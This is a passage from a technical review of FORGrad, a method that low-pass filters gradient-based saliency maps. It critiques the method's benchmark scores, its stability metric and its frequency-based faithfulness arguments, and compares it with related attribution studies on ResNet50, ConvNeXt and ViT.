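On ConvNeXt, filtered Saliency ranks first with a score of 0.53, ahead of Sobol at 0.49, although Sobol is better on both faithfulness and μFidelity. Sobol falls behind because it loses 0.16 points for instability, while Saliency loses almost none. Without that penalty, Sobol would lead 0.65 to 0.53.

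The stability scores may depend more on the size of the numbers in a map than on its reliability. Multiplying every value in a map by 0.001 doesn't change the order of the pixels, the faithfulness score or μFidelity, but it shrinks the change caused by noise a thousandfold unless the metric corrects for scale. The scores on ConvNeXt suggest that it does not. SmoothGrad scores 0.00004 and VarGrad, which works with squared quantities, scores 0.0000000001, while the black-box methods score around 0.15. VarGrad and SquareGrad also lead by a wide margin on ResNet50 because their stability scores are close to zero.

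The ResNet50 ranking also has a small error. It gives filtered VarGrad a combined score of 0.82, but the component scores add up to about 0.79. The method would rank second with either score.

### Filtering the gradient or the finished map

Xplique's version of FORGrad filters the finished map, while the benchmark version filters the gradient before the map is built. The order matters because most methods transform the gradient in a way that does not commute with the filter. Saliency, for example, takes absolute values. Filtering a gradient of (1, −1, 1, −1) first reduces it to zero, but taking absolute values first gives (1, 1, 1, 1), which the filter does not change.

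Muzellec and colleagues compared the two versions on ResNet50. Filtering the finished map raised SmoothGrad's faithfulness from 0.23 to 0.32, and filtering the gradient raised it to 0.37. Integrated Gradients rose from 0.24 to 0.26 with the map filtered and to 0.31 with the gradient filtered. Saliency reached 0.28 with either version. Averaged over all seven white-box methods, filtering the map gave a little more than half the gain of filtering the gradient. Users of the library function should therefore expect smaller gains than those in the benchmark, especially if they keep the default cut-off.

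With SmoothGrad, filtering each noisy gradient and then averaging gives exactly the same result as averaging first and then filtering. The difference of 0.05 must therefore come from a later step, such as taking absolute values, or from a different cut-off.

### Does the filtered map still depend on the network?

A map that only highlights a smooth patch in the middle of the picture could score well on many photographs, whatever the network had learned. Muzellec and colleagues checked for this with a test that Julius Adebayo and coauthors introduced in 2018. It replaces the weights in various layers of the network with random ones and computes the map again. A method fails if its map stays much the same. The test is a sensible precaution for a filter that smooths maps, but the evidence consists of heat maps from ResNet50 that readers have to compare by eye. Even a clear pass would not show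 that a map is right, because a wrong map can also change when the weights do.

### Why does μFidelity hardly move?

Using random maps made of either low or high frequencies, Muzellec and colleagues argue that μFidelity is largely insensitive to a map's frequency content. Filtering may therefore remove artifacts and improve faithfulness without raising μFidelity.

Arithmetic supports them if the metric removes pixels in blocks. If filtering changes the attributions in a block of four pixels from (4, 0, 4, 0) to (2, 2, 2, 2), their sum is still 8. If the metric instead picks single pixels at random, the sums differ, and removing meaningless variation between neighboring pixels should raise the correlation. In either case, a metric that hardly responds to the filter can't be used to confirm that the filter improved the explanation.

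### A different baseline, and where the gain comes from

Muzellec and colleagues repeated the ResNet50 test, replacing the missing pixels with random noise instead of black. Filtering improved all seven white-box methods, including VarGrad and SquareGrad, which had gained nothing with the black baseline. This is good evidence that the improvement does not depend on one choice of baseline.

The comparison with black-box methods does depend on it. Filtered SmoothGrad, which had beaten HSIC 0.37 to 0.33, now scores 0.21 against HSIC's 0.36. Filtered Integrated Gradients drops to 0.07. The best filtered method, Guided Backpropagation, scores 0.32, below HSIC, RISE, Sobol and Grad-CAM++.

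This test also has separate results for the two halves of the faithfulness score, Insertion and Deletion. Saliency's Insertion score rises from 0.27 to 0.37, while its Deletion score gets slightly worse, from 0.08 to 0.09. Gradient × Input also improves on Insertion, from 0.23 to 0.33, and gets worse on Deletion, from 0.08 to 0.11. On average across the seven methods, Insertion improves by about 0.05 and Deletion worsens by about 0.01.

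A statistical comparison by Muzellec and colleagues also supports this. It uses Bayes factors, which are how many times more probable the data are if filtering makes a difference than if it makes none. The factor is 11.33 for Insertion, which is fairly strong evidence of a difference, and 1.79 for Deletion, which is close to no evidence. FORGrad's higher faithfulness is therefore mainly a higher score on Insertion, the test that favors spread-out maps.

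## Are the filtered maps truer to the model?

Smoothing alone may raise the Insertion score, so a better score does not show that the removed frequencies were false. In a second argument that uses neither Insertion nor Deletion, Muzellec and colleagues report that a filtered gradient predicts changes in the class score almost as well as the full gradient.

### Predicting the score with a filtered gradient

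A gradient predicts how the score will respond to a small change in the image. If ε is such a change, with one value for each pixel, then

$$f(x+\varepsilon) \approx f(x) + \varepsilon \cdot \nabla_x f(x)$$

where the dot means multiplying pixel by pixel and adding up the results. Muzellec and colleagues put the filtered gradient into this formula and measured the error:

$$\zeta(x,\sigma) = \big\| f(x+\varepsilon) - \big(f(x) + \varepsilon \cdot \nabla^{\sigma}_x f(x)\big) \big\|_2$$

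Muzellec, Fel and coauthors divided the error of the filtered gradient by the error of the unfiltered gradient, so a ratio of 1 means that filtering did not change the error. For comparison, they replaced the gradient with zeros, with a shuffled copy of itself and with uniform noise. In the appendix, they also tried smooth blobs (two-dimensional Gaussians) at random positions.

Even at a cut-off of 5, the filtered gradient's error was closer to the full gradient's than to any replacement's. On ConvNeXt and ViT, the zero and shuffled gradients had about ten times the error of the most heavily filtered gradient, and the blobs had at least twice its error. The blobs are smooth but unrelated to the network, so smoothness alone cannot explain the filtered gradient's low error. Muzellec and colleagues conclude that the high frequencies are "non-informative" and amount to noise, though in their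 appendix they claim only that the high frequencies are less informative than the low ones.

The result depends on the choice of ε. By Parseval's identity, the predicted change is also a sum over frequencies:

$$\varepsilon \cdot \nabla_x f(x) = \frac{1}{WH}\sum_{k} \overline{\hat{\varepsilon}(k)}\;\widehat{\nabla_x f}(k)$$

Each frequency of the gradient affects the error only to the extent that ε contains that frequency. If ε is smooth, the high-frequency terms are already close to zero, so filtering them out hardly changes the error, even if those frequencies are important to the network.

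Take the gradient (5, 3, 1, −1) again, which the filter turns into (4, 4, 0, 0), and suppose that the score is exactly linear, so the full gradient makes no errors:

| Change to the four pixels | True change in the score | Prediction of the filtered gradient |
|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| (0.1, 0.1, −0.1, −0.1) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1) | 0.4 | 0 |

The filter looks harmless in the first two rows and misses the whole effect in the third.

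Muzellec and colleagues say they used "different values of ε" but not how they drew them. Their results show that they can't have brightened every pixel equally. Shuffling a gradient doesn't change its sum, so with equal brightening the shuffled control would have done as well as the real gradient, but it did worse.

The results are also hard to explain if ε was independent noise at each pixel. Such noise contains all frequencies equally, so the ratio of the filter's typical error to the typical change in the score would be the square root of the share of the gradient's energy (its sum of squares) that the filter removes. In the example, that is √(4/36), or one third. The zero gradient's error is the whole change in the score. If the most heavily filtered gradient has a tenth of that error, the removed frequencies can hold only about 1% of the energy. Yet white-box maps supposedly have substantial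 power across almost the whole spectrum. Either ε was mostly smooth, in which case the test provides little evidence about high frequencies, or these gradients contained less high-frequency energy than the diagnosis implies.

A more direct test would add only high-frequency patterns to the images. If the patterns were small enough, the full gradient would correctly predict the change in score, because it is the derivative of the score. In that sense, its high frequencies can't be errors. A more defensible claim is that the network is sensitive to these patterns but they seldom matter, because photographs contain little of them. Filtering would then be more useful for explaining why a photograph got its score than for finding what could change it.

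The tuned cut-offs do not suggest a clear boundary between artifact and signal either. Muzellec and colleagues found that the best cut-off varied between methods on the same network, and that the best one for faithfulness was not always the best for μFidelity.

### Can gradient spectra reveal what a network relies on?

Fel and Serre also coauthored a study that treats the high frequencies in gradient maps as information about the network. Garity, Fel and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Frequency in Shaping Features from Artificial Vision Models*, computed Saliency, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad maps for more than 150 networks. They worked out the share of a map's energy Ē(ω) at each frequency ω and took the average frequency:

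$$\Lambda = \sum_{\omega} \omega\,\bar{E}(\omega)$$

More accurate networks had lower scores, and transformers tended to score lower than convolutional networks of equal accuracy. Garity and colleagues concluded that better networks rely more on low-frequency features.

But if pooling and striding put high frequencies into the gradient, Λ partly measures architecture. Suppose all of a map's energy is at frequency 5, so Λ = 5. If a checkerboard at frequency 100 then makes up a tenth of the energy, Λ rises to 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 100 = 14.5, although the network has learned nothing new. Muzellec and colleagues found nearly the same frequency profile in trained and untrained ResNets, and an untrained network has no learned features to rely on. Transformers could score lower simply because they lack max-pooling. The trend with accuracy could have a similar cause if the more accurate networks also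 use less max-pooling.

Design choices other than pooling could also affect Λ. In their paper on complexity and faithfulness, Mehrpanah and colleagues found that batch normalization, which rescales a layer's values during training, greatly increased the high-frequency content of the gradient.

Garity and colleagues also ran an experiment without gradients. The Fourier transform gives each wave in an image a strength and a phase, which sets where the wave's peaks fall. The researchers mixed the phases of 5,000 ImageNet images and tested whether the networks classified the results by phase. More accurate networks did so more often, though the best reached only about half of human performance. This is evidence about the networks' behavior, but it concerns phase in general, so it does not confirm that they rely on low frequencies.

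The two papers are compatible if architecture sets a baseline for the spectrum and training shifts it. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues, 2024), which Fel also coauthored, provides some evidence for this. It compares an ordinary ResNet with ResNets trained to withstand adversarial attacks (small image changes designed to fool a classifier). Averaged over 1,000 explanations, the attack-resistant networks relied less on fine detail. This agrees with earlier studies that removed frequency bands from the images themselves, so the difference is unlikely to be an artifact of the gradient.

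Garity and colleagues could separate the two influences by computing Λ for an untrained copy of each network and subtracting it, but they don't report this comparison.

### Can smoothing make a map less faithful?

Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that the apparent noise in a gradient reflects the network's real reliance on high-frequency information. On their account, a smoothed map explains a substitute network $\tilde f$, and the "explanation gap" is the squared distance between the two networks' gradients, added up over the data:

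$$G = \int \big|\nabla \tilde f(x) - \nabla f(x)\big|^2\,dx$$

The raw gradient has a gap of zero. In the four-pixel example, the filter removes (1, −1, 1, −1), which gives a gap of 4 for that image.

For FORGrad, a natural substitute is a network that blurs its input with the same filter P before classifying it. The gradient of this network is P∇f(Px), while FORGrad computes P∇f(x). The two are equal if the photograph contains no frequencies above the cut-off. But at a cut-off of 10, the blurred input would keep so little detail that the substitute would probably misclassify many photographs.

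Most smoothing methods don't explicitly define their substitute network, so Mehrpanah and colleagues measure the gap indirectly. They compute a map's "expected frequency", using almost the same formula as Λ, and take the absolute difference from the expected frequency of the raw gradient. The table gives averages over 1,000 images. The small network classifies images from Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and its second version uses a smoothed form of ReLU.

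| Map | Small ReLU network: frequency | Gap | Smoothed ReLU: frequency | Gap | ResNet50: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.396 | 0.007 | 0.205 | 0.003 | 0.010 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 | 0.017 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.300 | 0.090 | 0.202 | 0.000 | 0.031 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293 | 0.097 | 0.177 | 0.025 | 0.130 |

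Smoothing the network itself nearly halved the frequency of the raw gradient, and the map still explained the network in use. Smoothing also lowered accuracy on validation images, which Mehrpanah and colleagues attribute to the network's reduced ability to learn high-frequency information. If they are right, fine detail helps with classification, and a filter that discards it hides part of what the decision depends on. But ReLU networks are also easier to train, which may account for some of the difference in accuracy.

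The indirect measure compares only how smooth two maps are, which is a serious weakness. The maps (4, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 4, 0) have the same power spectrum, so the measured gap between them is zero, although they highlight different pixels and the squared distance between them is 32. A map could therefore highlight the wrong object and still get a perfect score, and a filter that makes a map smoother always gets a worse score. Mehrpanah and colleagues did not test FORGrad, and a large gap would show only that the filter had changed the gradient a lot, not that the map had become less accurate.

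Wróbel and colleagues take a position between these two. They accept that the grid patterns in transformer maps contribute to the model's overall behavior, but remove them because the patterns are much the same for every image and so explain little about any one prediction. This defense fits FORGrad less well, because its filter removes everything above the cut-off, including detail specific to the image.

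### Later tests

Muzellec and colleagues caution that new metrics could change their results. Møller and colleagues later used much the same metric, but with a blurred starting image for Insertion, to test FORGrad on Saliency, Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP, a relative of Integrated Gradients that averages over random baselines. They label the comparison ResNet50, but its unfiltered scores match their averages over four networks (ResNet50, ConvNeXt, VGG16 and ViT):

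| Method | Unfiltered, in the FORGrad comparison | With FORGrad | Unfiltered, four-network average | Unfiltered, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.294 | 0.308 | 0.294 | 0.396 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.374 | 0.407 | 0.374 | 0.397 |
| Grad-SHAP | 0.343 | 0.354 | 0.343 | 0.389 |

If the filtered scores are also averages, FORGrad brought small average gains across the four networks. If they are for ResNet50 alone, FORGrad made Saliency and Grad-SHAP worse and improved Integrated Gradients by only 0.010. This comparison therefore doesn't establish the gain on ResNet50.

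The same confusion affects the comparison with Ra-NEM, the method that Møller and colleagues propose. They correctly list its ResNet50 score as 0.607, but its average across four networks is 0.494. If the filtered scores are also averages, comparing like with like reduces Ra-NEM's lead over filtered Integrated Gradients from 0.200 to 0.087.

Ra-NEM explains an image with a second network, trained on 10,000 images to rank pixels, instead of the input gradient. During training, it keeps a random number of the top-ranked pixels, replaces the rest, and adjusts its ranking so that the classifier still recognizes the image. This amounts to optimizing the area under the Insertion and Deletion curves directly, so we should expect it to score well. FORGrad tunes only one number on the same kind of score. Ra-NEM also did well on a related metric, the share of the image one must remove to change the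 predicted class. On ResNet50, that share was 17% for Ra-NEM, 24% for RISE and 31% for Integrated Gradients.

Møller and colleagues suggest that smooth, connected masks may suit ResNet50 and VGG16 but not ViT and ConvNeXt, which divide the image into patches. RISE, whose maps are always smooth, scored 0.568 on ResNet50 and 0.532 on VGG16, but only 0.336 on ViT and 0.253 on ConvNeXt. Unfiltered Integrated Gradients beat RISE on both patch-based networks. Their suggestion would help explain why FORGrad helps less on ViT and lowered the score of Integrated Gradients on ConvNeXt.

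Yavari, Mohamadi and colleagues (2025), in *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer*, also found that the useful frequencies depend on the network, but in a different pattern. Their method, FAMPE, changes an image step by step toward a different classification and scores each pixel by its contribution. Each step perturbs low and high frequencies separately, weighting the low ones by α and the high ones by 1 − α. On 1,000 ImageNet images, the α with the best Insertion score was 0.7 for ResNet-50 and 0.8 for VGG-16 and ViT-B/16, which favors low frequencies. But it was 0.4 for Inception-v3 and 0.1 for MaxViT-T, a transformer that also uses convolutions, which favors high frequencies. A low-pass filter can't do that. However, FAMPE alters the image rather than the gradient, and Yavari and colleagues did not test FORGrad.

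The results from Yavari and colleagues also illustrate the risk of tuning on Insertion. Choosing α separately for each image raised the Insertion score on all five networks. As an independent check, they used two measures on each network to test how well the maps matched boxes around the objects. The match improved significantly in three of these ten comparisons, got worse in one and showed no clear change in six. They recommend checking any method tuned on Insertion with a separate measure, and that advice would apply to FORGrad too.

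### Keeping the scales apart

The Wavelet Attribution Method of Kasmi and colleagues (ICML 2025) keeps the high frequencies and reports them separately. It computes the gradient with respect to wavelet coefficients instead of pixels. A wavelet is a short wave with a position and a scale, so each coefficient describes coarse or fine structure in one part of the image.

The simplest version of the wavelet method represents two pixels a and b by their average m = (a + b)/2 and half their difference d = (a − b)/2. If the pixel gradient is (4, 0), the gradient is 4 with respect to m and 4 with respect to d. A low-pass filter would keep only the gradient for m, while the wavelet method keeps both and assigns them to different scales. In one example, the network recognizes an elephant by its trunk and ears, and the method divides the importance of these areas among coarse edges, contours and fine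 texture.

Kasmi and colleagues use Muzellec and colleagues' definition of faithfulness, but leave FORGrad out of their main comparison. On 1,000 ImageNet images and an EfficientNet, the wavelet version of Integrated Gradients scored 0.370, compared with 0.061 for Grad-CAM and zero for ordinary Integrated Gradients. The 0.370 doesn't match the listed Insertion and Deletion scores, 0.447 and 0.049, which differ by 0.398.

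Kasmi and colleagues also argue that pixel maps in general, including those that FORGrad produces, can show which parts of an image a network relies on but are poorly suited to showing what it detects there. Separating the scales does not remove artifacts, though. Max-pooling also produces the gradient (4, 0) when it passes everything to the larger of two pixels, and the wavelet method would count the resulting 4 for d as reliance on fine detail.
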